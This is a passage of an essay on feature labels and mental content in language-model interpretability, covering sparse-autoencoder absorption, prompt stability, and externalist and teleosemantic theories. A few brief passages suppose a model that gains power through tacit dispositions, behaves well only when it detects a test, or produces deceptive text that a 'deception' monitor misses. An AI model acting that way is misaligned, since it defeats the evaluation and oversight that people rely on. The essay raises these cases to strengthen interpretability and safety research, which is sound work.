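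One reply is that only some inferences contribute to a word's meaning. Perhaps "it is an animal" is part of the meaning of "dog" but "it might bite" is not. It is hard to find a principle for deciding which inferences count. W. V. O. Quine had argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, not one at a time, which makes it hard to separate what is true because of meaning from what people merely believe. Michael Dummett proposed an order of dependence, in which a complex sentence gets its meaning from logically simpler ones. This works better for logical words such as "if" than for descriptive words such as "hot".

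Fodor and Lepore noticed that the claim that someone who has one belief must have some others is ambiguous. If it means that she must have particular other beliefs, we still lack a principle for identifying them. If any others will do, two people could share a belief about dogs and no other beliefs, and we would still have no account of what makes it the same belief.

Peter Pagin replies that many roles can share one meaning, just as different handfuls of coins can add up to a pound. Fred's change of mind then changes a role but may leave its meaning the same. This shows that holism is consistent with communication, but we still need an account of which roles share a meaning.

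Other defenders of the theory, including Harman, require only similarity, not exact sameness. On this view, what Fred means by "brown cow" before and after he changes his mind is similar enough for most purposes. Fodor and Lepore objected that we can't compare two networks of belief without first pairing up their parts, and that pairing them by content assumes the sameness that similarity was meant to replace. The objection is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can pair states by the inputs that produce them. But similarity comes in degrees, so researchers still have to decide how similar two states must be to share a label.

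Unlike Fred, a trained model keeps the same weights from one prompt to the next unless someone trains it further, so there is a fixed set of facts about what each feature would do in every possible context. In this sense, a feature's total role never changes. But a label sums up that role in a word or two, usually after tests in a small sample of contexts, and it may be wrong about the rest.

### Use in the network

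Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that feature labels often imply more than is justified. Echoing Wittgenstein, he suggested that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that we have no particular reason to expect this use to be the same in every context.

Smith's first example came from his own work on how small Pythia models handle relative clauses. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man holds are old", the model has to keep the information that "keys" is plural, and Smith found features that seemed to carry it. When he looked at the texts that activated these features most strongly across a whole dataset, many of them appeared to be about something more specific. He thinks they could still mean just "singular" or "plural" within the circuit for relative clauses. The "plural nouns" features in McCann's study that were active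 in algebra may also mean different things in different contexts.

A feature whose meaning seems to vary across contexts may just have a poor label. In Othello-GPT, a direction labelled "black" would seem to change its meaning every turn, but the label "mine" fits it throughout the game. Smith's features might likewise have one description that covers both uses. But if the best description we can find is "plural in relative clauses, or algebra elsewhere", we have only listed the contexts, and a separate label for each would be more informative.

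His second example is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. A counter value of 4 need not correspond to anything the user typed or the program will print. A researcher could discover the counter's role by changing it and watching the program stop early, but she would need some idea of the program first. Someone who tried to label it only from the inputs that activate it would probably find no pattern. A network could contain similar variables, whose contents would make sense only as parts of a procedure.

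A system can also know something without having any state that stands for it. Smith takes this idea from Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess player who pictures the board in her head still has to work out how a knight could move on it. If she consults a mental statement of the rule, something has to apply that statement, and if applying it takes another statement, a regress begins. At some point, there must be processes that respond in the right way without consulting a statement. Her knowledge of how knights move may lie in those dispositions, with no separate state that means "knights move like this".

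Smith applies this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If it chooses one move over another because a long search gave the first a better expected result, some internal state will register the decision, but there may be no state that represents the reason for it. Animals can be good at leaving descendants because many separate habits contribute to this, without representing it as a goal. The bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic is similar, with many separate heuristics contributing to the sum of two numbers.

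Tacit knowledge limits what a catalogue of features can rule out. Even if no feature in a model represents the goal of gaining power, the model could still pursue that goal through many dispositions whose joint effect is to gain power. But tacit knowledge gives us no reason to doubt a particular label such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

### Features with arbitrary exceptions

Some labels fail in new contexts because of the method used to find the features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and studied it using a task with undisputed answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by a new word, and examined sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had already trained on the model.

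One feature seemed to represent "starts with S". It detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. It was inactive on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A different feature, active on variants of "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction was only slightly similar to that of a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth as similar as the first feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount in the probe's direction.

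Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution mattered by setting the "short" feature to zero. This affected the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. After they removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

The cause is the autoencoder's penalty on total activity. Suppose that s is a direction for "starts with S" and h is a direction for everything else about the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so the word produces the activity s + h. An autoencoder could rebuild this in two ways:

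- with one feature for s and one for h, each with an activity of 1, for a total of 2
- with a single "short" feature whose direction is (s + h)/√2, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41

Both rebuild the activity perfectly, but the second receives a smaller penalty. Training therefore tends to switch off the "starts with S" feature whenever the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

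They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main feature is inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. A related effect, feature splitting, is less troublesome. In one autoencoder, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for small l. Neither feature covers every case, but a researcher who finds both can use them together.

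In absorption, the autoencoder's unit fails to keep the same role across words, but this doesn't show that the model itself represents first letters differently in different words. The probe still classified "short" as a word starting with S, and activity along the probe's direction still affected the answer. The unit's failure is a serious problem, however, for anyone who relies on it. A monitor that tracked only a feature labelled "deception" could miss any kind of deceptive text that had a feature of its own.

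### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of an autoencoder's dictionary, its full set of features, also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured whether this helped the smaller one reconstruct the model's activity more accurately.

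Adding features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. In the larger dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for "make sure", had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding other features made the results worse, because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had.

However, the features in a larger dictionary can be partly broken down into simpler ones, so it is not simply a more complete list. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to do this for the directions of 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the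 time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The pieces accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the combinations left out much of what the original features contained.

Leask and colleagues give an example, taken from Smith, of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small autoencoder might find six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might find nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. "Blue square" accurately describes when one of the nine is active, but the network has no separate unit for blue squares. If later layers respond to the colour in the same way whatever the shape, that would be a reason to prefer the six features, even though sparsity alone would favour the nine.

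A researcher has to choose a dictionary before asking whether its features keep their roles. Leask and colleagues recommend using a dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists. They studied only two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries, but the sparsity penalty pushes dictionaries towards features that combine simpler ones, and larger dictionaries are trained with the same penalty.

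### Roles that persist across prompts

Studies that look for larger structures have found more stability. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model uses a different mechanism for each kind of prompt, since small changes in a prompt can greatly change its accuracy. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words in different ways, its accuracy varied by as much as a factor of four.

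Researchers compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". To see what each attention head contributed, they translated its output directly into the words it most promoted. Some heads promoted a description of the task. For instance, the same head in layer 16 promoted "cities" on both of these prompts. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 per cent of these task-describing heads were common to both kinds of prompt.

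The heads also had similar effects for both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activity from one kind of prompt and patched it into a bare prompt, such as "Japan:", which gives the model no task. Amplified activity from either kind raised accuracy by a similar amount, but activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Depending on the task, the patches recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's performance, so these heads are sometimes only a small part of the mechanism. The test for including a head was also generous, requiring only that one of its ten most promoted words match a list of terms for the task on at least a tenth of the prompts.

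The head that promoted "cities" promoted "companies" when the prompt was about who makes a certain car. "Cities" is therefore a bad label for the head in general, although "the kind of answer wanted" fits both cases. A head can write many directions into the model's activity, and each may have a constant meaning even though the head's output varies.

A model's behaviour can be unstable even when its components keep stable roles. Yang and colleagues gave a model the list "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", where the intended task was to name each product's maker. The model output "America" instead of "Dodge", apparently because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. Ambiguous examples like this one weakened the attention heads for the intended task and strengthened those for naming a country. The prompt changed which heads were active and how strongly, but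 each head may have kept its usual role.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether relations between concepts persist. They showed models up to 48 descriptions with their answers, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. Llama-3.1 70B was right 75 per cent of the time after one example and 88 per cent after 24. From the middle layers onwards, its activity for different concepts lay largely within one shared group of directions.

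The researchers compared two contexts, each a different set of examples, by measuring how similar each pair of concepts was in each context and then correlating the two sets of similarities. This is close to what defenders of conceptual roles mean by similarity of role. The descriptions in the prompts pair the concepts across the two contexts, as Fodor and Lepore asked. The correlation rose with the number of examples, up to about 24.

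Xu and colleagues then tested whether the model used these relations. They took the difference between the activity for two concepts in one context, rotated it to line up with a second context, and added it to the activity for one of the concepts in that second context. The model's answer shifted towards the other concept almost as much as it did with the difference measured in the second context, and far more than with random directions. They had learned the rotation from other concepts, so it could not have stored the right answers.

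Because the test allows a rotation, it shows that the relations between concepts carry over from one context to another, but not that each concept keeps exactly the same direction. Conceptual-role semantics could accommodate a change of direction, since it ties content to a position in a pattern. But if a researcher had attached labels to fixed directions, those labels might not apply in the new context.

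The evidence for a shared structure has limits. The main test used the same task in every context and varied only the examples. Removing the shared directions lowered the probability of the right answer but did not destroy the model's performance, which suggests that the model had other ways of reaching the answer. The effects were also weaker in smaller models.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

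If a feature's role is stable, a researcher who finds it in familiar contexts should be able to predict something about unfamiliar ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would still answer correctly after they changed parts of a prompt that should not affect the answer, using five tasks and ten kinds of change.

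In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two amounts. An algorithm for this checks the price against each limit and then combines the results. The researchers first located the activity that corresponded to the algorithm's variables on ordinary prompts. They then used a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt was right. They copied the activity for a variable from the new prompt into runs on prompts that the model had already answered correctly, and predicted a right answer if the outputs changed as the algorithm required.

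They compared the method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for four of the ten changes (guessing would score 0.5).

| Task | Change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe on the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a price range | Currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Saying which of two people receives something | Names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
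| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. On ordinary price prompts, the probe did better, with 0.955 compared with 0.907. It apparently relied on signals that correlated with correct answers only while the currency stayed the same.

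This is good evidence that roles found in some contexts can carry over to others. But the method also depends on roles sometimes failing to carry over, because it uses the fact that the variable loses its usual effect on many prompts the model gets wrong. It helped that Huang and colleagues already knew a suitable algorithm for some tasks. On the multiple-choice questions, where they knew little about the mechanism, their method outperformed the alternatives only slightly. The method also predicts only whether an answer is correct, and does not show what the variable represents.

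Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. A model could learn either of two rules:

- Equal count: o(n) = c(n)
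- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so all the models could reach at least 99 per cent accuracy whichever rule they learned. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but breaks the nesting rule because the third symbol closes a second bracket when only one has been opened.

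One could examine the models' attention heads on familiar strings before looking at their answers to the new strings. Some heads distinguished symbols where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the other symbols. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Looking for such a head would have missed 32 per cent of the models that followed the rule, because they had none.

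Li and colleagues could predict the rule for new models better from a model's depth and other training settings alone (AUROC 0.95) than from the heads (0.85). But for a combination of settings that the predictor had not seen, the heads did better (0.73, compared with 0.54 for the settings alone).

The heads had two different causal roles. On "())(", a violation-detecting head would attend mostly to the third symbol. A sign-matching head would attend mostly to the other three, because it attends to symbols in the same condition as the last one. Li and colleagues removed these patterns by making the heads attend equally to every earlier symbol. Models with violation-detecting heads on the new strings then followed the nesting rule less well, as expected. Models with sign-matching heads followed it better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence indicated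 that a model followed it.

A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. Removing all the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on the new strings. The effects on the two sets of strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who had tested the heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they did almost nothing.

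Eighteen of the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, judged the new strings by whether they began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, where it gives many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

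In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, and a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary ("does" in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance") predicted which rule a model would follow. Removing such heads barely changed the models' behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can use internal patterns as signs of a model's algorithm whether or not those patterns carry it out. This helps answer the evidential question, but on Harding's account a pattern that the model doesn't use doesn't represent the rule, however well it predicts the model's behaviour.

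Both studies of prediction used fairly small models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to test the same idea on leading open mathematical models and olympiad problems. Competitors receive a problem that a model has solved and must use the model's internal activity to predict whether it would still succeed after a certain kind of change, such as different numbers. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

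## What training history and surroundings add

Externalists about content hold that features in two networks could represent different things because the networks had different histories or surroundings, even if the networks behaved alike and their features had the same roles in every context. If externalists are right, no experiment on a network alone could establish what its features represent.

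### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, whose chemical formula he shortened to XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew what the liquids were made of, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about them, such as that the stuff is clear and quenches thirst. Yet Putnam held that the first woman's word referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, and he concluded that "meanings ain't in the head". In his view, the woman on Earth would have been wrong if she had called a glass of XYZ water.

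Human bodies are largely water, so the two women could not be exact copies, but two language models could be. Suppose someone on each planet trained a model on everything people had written by 1750. The texts would match letter for letter, and the same training procedure would produce the same weights. If each model had a feature for water, every probe and intervention would give identical results for both. By Putnam's reasoning, one feature would still represent H₂O and the other XYZ, so content would not supervene on the models' internal states. As Egan explains the term in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, content supervenes on internal states only if it can't differ without a difference in those states.

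Burge, in *Individualism and the Mental*, varied only how other people use a word. A man who has arthritis in his ankles comes to believe that he has it in his thigh too. His doctor tells him that arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same dispositions and aches, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. In that community, he is right when he says he has arthritis in his thigh. In McKinsey's version, the man's entire personal history is the same in both situations, and only his community's use of the word differs.

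Some philosophers reply that the man has his own concept of arthritis, which includes ailments of the thigh, so his belief is true in both communities. His deference to the doctor counts against this, since someone with a private concept would have no reason to accept the correction. Burge's case is harder to reproduce with a network, because a model learns from a community's dictionaries and medical articles, and a difference in how people used the word would usually change its weights. The case could still arise for a model trained on a small sample of text that happened to be the same in both communities.

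These cases make it plausible that internal causal role does not fix reference. They matter less for prediction, since anyone who knew how one twin model behaved would also know how the other behaved. They also do not settle which of the many things in a system's surroundings a state represents, or when the state misrepresents them.

### Functions and mistakes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Animals with hearts survived because their hearts pumped, and the thumping made no difference. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the selected-effects theory as the dominant view of functions. According to this theory, a trait's function is whatever past examples of it did that explains why the trait persists. A failing heart therefore still has the function of pumping blood.

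Teleosemantics applies this idea to content. Its central claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use it. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of carrying information about edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire although there is no edge, they fail to perform that function and so misrepresent what is there.

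A state can have a function that it seldom fulfils. Suppose a bird uses 1 unit of energy each time it takes flight, and being slow to escape a hawk does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units. The bird should then fly off whenever the chance of a hawk is greater than 1 in 1,000. If a typical rustle in the grass means a 1 in 100 chance, the bird should fly off when it hears one, even though 99 out of 100 of these alarms will be false. The alarm still represents a hawk, because birds have it as a result of the rare occasions when there was one. Mutual information couldn't support this answer, because the false alarms are so common.

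A state's function does not always determine a single content. Ruth Millikan focuses on a state's consumers, the parts of the system that use it. A frog's tongue and stomach can do their job only if there is food where the tongue strikes, so on her view the frog's state represents food. Karen Neander focuses on what the state has the function of responding to. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, she holds that toads evolved states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because this helped them hunt, and that the states represent such objects. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. They can disagree about this even if they agree about every event in the animals' evolution.

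Nicholas Shea's theory, set out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is easier to apply to networks because it does not require biological evolution. It applies when selection or learning from feedback has stabilised an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances. The system produces that outcome by using internal states and exploiting some of their relations to the world. Such a relation may be a correlation, or a match in structure like the one between a map and a city. A state represents whatever it must be related to in this way for us to explain the system's success.

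Othello-GPT fits this pattern well. Training stabilised the prediction of legal moves, and the network makes these predictions using internal states that correlate with the board. If the state for "mine" is active when the disc belongs to the opponent, it misrepresents the board, even if the network still predicts a legal move.

### Duplicates without a history

If content depends on history, the internal states of an exact copy that formed by accident should have none. In Donald Davidson's 1987 example, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, the Swampman, who walks and talks like the original. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recount Shea's answer that the Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results.

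Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a similar case, which they call Swamp LLM. Someone gives a new language model random weights, which by chance exactly match those of a fully trained model. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the odds against this would be about 10 to the power of 34 billion to one if every setting were equally likely. They hold that the accidental model represents nothing, because no process selected its states for carrying information and so there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a little further training would begin to provide that basis.

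In a second case, a model trained only on text happens to end up with the same weights as one also trained on human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the text-only model has only the contents that its own training could establish. Identical features in the two models could therefore differ in content, or one could have content and the other none.

This is consistent, but awkward for interpretability. A researcher who edited the board state in an accidental copy of Othello-GPT would get the same legal moves as in the original, and "the network now represents this disc as mine" would seem to explain them equally well. A defender can reply that in the original the label also explains why the network's states suit the task so well, whereas in the copy that fit is a coincidence. This reply is fair if we want to know how a network came to succeed, but has less force if we want to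 know what it will do next.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* therefore looks for functions in the present. This 2026 conference abstract defines a system's deployment function as whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about the component. The abstract gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the minerals, but they wanted durable concrete, and the abstract argues that wanting it was enough to give the minerals the function of forming the plates.

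On this account, the accidental model would gain functions as soon as someone used it, and a component that failed to perform its function could misrepresent. According to the abstract, this suits interpretability researchers, who mostly want to understand models in their current uses. But suppose a model has a state that is active during tests, and the model behaves well only when that state is active. Nobody uses the model to get good behaviour only during tests, so the state contributes to nothing that people intend and has no deployment function. Yet safety researchers would particularly want to identify such a state. On a theory based on training history, the state could represent tests if training had rewarded the model for behaving well during them.

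### Three contents for a "Paris" feature

Suppose an autoencoder finds a feature in a language model that is active on most text about Paris. It could represent the city, the word "Paris", or the kind of context where the word tends to occur. These usually occur together, but not always. The table lists four texts and shows whether activation would be correct on each.

| Text | If it represents the city | If it represents the word | If it represents the contexts |
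|---|---|---|---|
| "The train to Paris leaves at noon" | Right | Right | Right |
| "The capital of France is" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "Paris Hilton gave an interview" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A novel that always calls the city "P—" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

A researcher can test such texts and check what altering the feature does to the output. Evidence from other languages would help too. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. If the "Paris" feature were also active on the Chinese name, which shares no letters with the English one, the English word would be a poor candidate for what the feature represents.

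Even a feature that was active on all texts about Paris and nothing else might represent either Paris or text about Paris. The model receives nothing about Paris except text, so no input could show which of the two the feature represents. On a historical theory, that depends on what training selected the feature to do.

### What predicting text selects for

Some critics think that a model trained only on text could not represent the city. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) compare such a model to a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate either of them, although it has never seen a coconut or a tree. They conclude that the octopus's messages have meaning only for the people who read them.

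Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that indirect causal links can be enough. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it. In the same way, Paris affected the people who wrote about it, and their writing affected the model. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a thing need not cause the state that represents it. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. These replies show that the feature could represent the city, but the word "Paris" and its contexts also have causal links to the feature, and more direct ones.

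Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that having a causal link is the easy part, and that the difficulty is to show that the model's states have the function of carrying information about the world. In the first stage of training, or pre-training, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log P(the actual next token)

Raising the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.11, using natural logarithms. The loss formula refers only to tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call token prediction the model's proximate function, and argue that a model may also have ultimate functions that concern the world.

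Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking the facts is an efficient way to predict text. Suppose writers express 1,000 facts in 500 ways each. A model could memorise 500,000 sentences, or it could learn the 1,000 facts and the 500 ways of expressing them, 1,500 items in all. Training should favour the shorter method, and therefore any internal states that track the facts. They regard Othello-GPT as the clearest example. They are more tentative about ordinary text, which has no fixed rules, and think that pre-training gives states the function of tracking facts only in limited domains.

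Goldstein and Levinstein make the bolder claim that language models meet all five of the conditions they survey from philosophers' work on representation: their states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of the world, and result from a process of selection. They think it doesn't matter that training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces the loss, while natural selection works on random mutations. That seems right, since a trait that a farmer breeds for can also have a function.

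Some of their evidence about structure bears directly on the "Paris" feature. The difference between a model's vectors for "Paris" and "France" is similar to the difference between those for "Tokyo" and "Japan". Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) used linear probes to read the positions of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2 models. These results count against the idea that the feature merely registers a word. They are weaker evidence that it represents the city rather than the contexts in which the city is mentioned, because people tend to mention neighbouring places together, and French and English prose therefore reflects the geography of France. Shea would also ask whether the model uses the positions, for instance to work out which of two cities is nearer. Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge less favourable findings. Vafa and colleagues, for example, showed that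 models can pass existing tests while the coherence of their internal world models varies.

The argument from efficiency is weakest where people write things that aren't true. If most writers repeat a myth about Paris, a model in pre-training will reduce its loss by predicting the myth. A state that tracked the truth would help only in predicting the writers who know it. What pre-training rewards therefore matches the contexts better than the city, although the two seldom differ on a subject that people write about accurately. In Othello-GPT's training data, the board and its contexts never differed, because every game followed the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein's own account supports this, since they say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts text. Their survey makes a good case that models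 represent something, but leaves open whether that is the city or its contexts.

### Feedback from people

After pre-training, companies usually train their models further on people's judgements of their answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the best argument that models represent the world. They imagine judges who choose the more accurate of two answers, and a method called direct preference optimisation, which reduces

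loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the answer the judges preferred and l is the one they rejected. The probability the model now gives an answer is p, and the probability it gave before this stage is p₀. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. Training makes w more likely relative to l. If the judges are right about Paris, a "Paris" feature helps reduce the loss when it contributes to true statements about the city, even where most writers repeat a myth.

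Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this connects the model to the world only through the people who rate its answers. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry whether or not anyone is watching, but in the formula above, the truth about Paris makes a difference only through the judges' choices. If the judges believe a myth, training will reward the myth, so the feature's function might be to track what judges approve of.

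A state can refer to the city even if it borrows its reference from other people. Burge's patient depends on others for the meaning of "arthritis", just as people who have never seen uranium depend on others for the meaning of "uranium". But Cojocariu's objection shows that feedback training leaves a choice between "true of the city" and "what informed people accept about it". Defenders of teleosemantics face the same kind of choice with the frog.

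Grindrod finds it odd that a stage as minor as feedback training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training gives the model most of its abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, and that simple animals have states with content while a more impressive system might have none. This is a good answer in principle, but it is harder to show that feedback training gave any particular feature a function. The "Paris" feature would already have existed, and feedback training is designed to keep the model near its earlier behaviour, so the feature may have survived only because nothing disturbed it. To support the claim, researchers would need to show that feedback training strengthened or preserved the feature because the feature made answers more accurate.

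### Pictures, tools and robots

Many current models accept images. If the "Paris" feature is active on a photograph of the Seine with no writing in it, the label "the word 'Paris'" no longer fits. Goldstein and Levinstein think the objection that models have no contact with the world is also weakened, because networks with much the same architecture can process pictures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. They discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Because its training rewards only correct matches, they doubt that its states have the function of tracking the things in the pictures. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their argument about pre-training. Paris shapes both what appears in a photograph of the Seine and what the caption says, so tracking the city seems an efficient way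 to match them. If efficiency can give a text model's states a function that concerns the world, it can presumably do the same for CLIP's.

Other models combine an already trained language model with a system for processing images, and train only the connection between the two. On a historical theory, the language model's features keep whatever contents they had before. The same applies to SayCan, a robotic system that uses a language model to break instructions into simple steps. The robot's successes and failures do not change the language model, so they give its features no new functions.

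Success in the world can affect what a feature represents when it affects training. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and physical actions together. Some of these models' states persist because they help the robot bring about a certain result. A similar case for Paris would be a model that is rewarded in training for booking journeys only if the traveller arrives in the right place. A feature that confused the French city with Paris, Texas, would lead to failures, whatever people had written or a judge believed. Of the kinds of training considered here, this would give the clearest reason to say that a feature represents the French city. The reason would be weaker if the reward came from a simulated booking website, because the feature would only have to track what counted as Paris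 in the simulation.

On a historical theory, a model that only uses tools after training gains nothing of this kind. If it looks up train times for Paris, the result enters as more text and does not change the weights. On the theory of deployment functions, however, it could be enough that people use the model to plan real journeys. Tools also make it less clear which system has the contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether they belong to the language model, to a planning component, or to the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools as it operates over time.

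### A model of language or of the world

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five standard positions on whether models have meanings. The positions differ over whether feedback training matters and whether meanings consist in relations between words or in reference to things. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that models represent language and not the world. When a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant thinks it stands for the word, for three reasons. Many tokens are word fragments, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment doesn't stand for part of a thing. The training data also consists of texts, and the people who make the models call them models of language.

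Ruyant concludes that a model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define through their choice of data and feedback. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user imagines how such a conversation would go. Treating the output as a direct description of the world misuses the model, much like using a map of Lisbon to find one's way around Brussels.

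This is a theory of what a model represents for its users, as a map or a scientific model does. It could be true even if the model's internal features represented cities. Ruyant's first reason is also weak when applied to features, because later layers combine information from several tokens, and a feature can respond to a whole name or description. His second reason is better, and the argument about myths supports it for models that have only been pre-trained. But his account of appropriate texts includes factual standards as well as linguistic ones. If an answer about Paris is appropriate only when it is accurate, the model's success depends partly on the city itself.

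Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models does not determine what they represent, because it doesn't distinguish correct activity from errors or mere correlations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to organise their inputs in similar ways because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. Researchers test for this similarity by checking whether two inputs that are close together in one model, such as sentences about Paris and Lyon, are also close together in another. But two models might also agree because they learned from much the same text. Landau and Keren cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though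 some local ones remained.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from representations in a stricter sense. A representation in this sense has a target, the system uses it in ways that are sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong by the standards of the system's own organisation. The "Paris" feature might be an excellent statistical encoding of the contexts in which people write about the city without representing the city in this sense. Wu argues that existing theories, including teleosemantics, cannot explain how a system goes from encoding to representing, because at some point they rely on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent.

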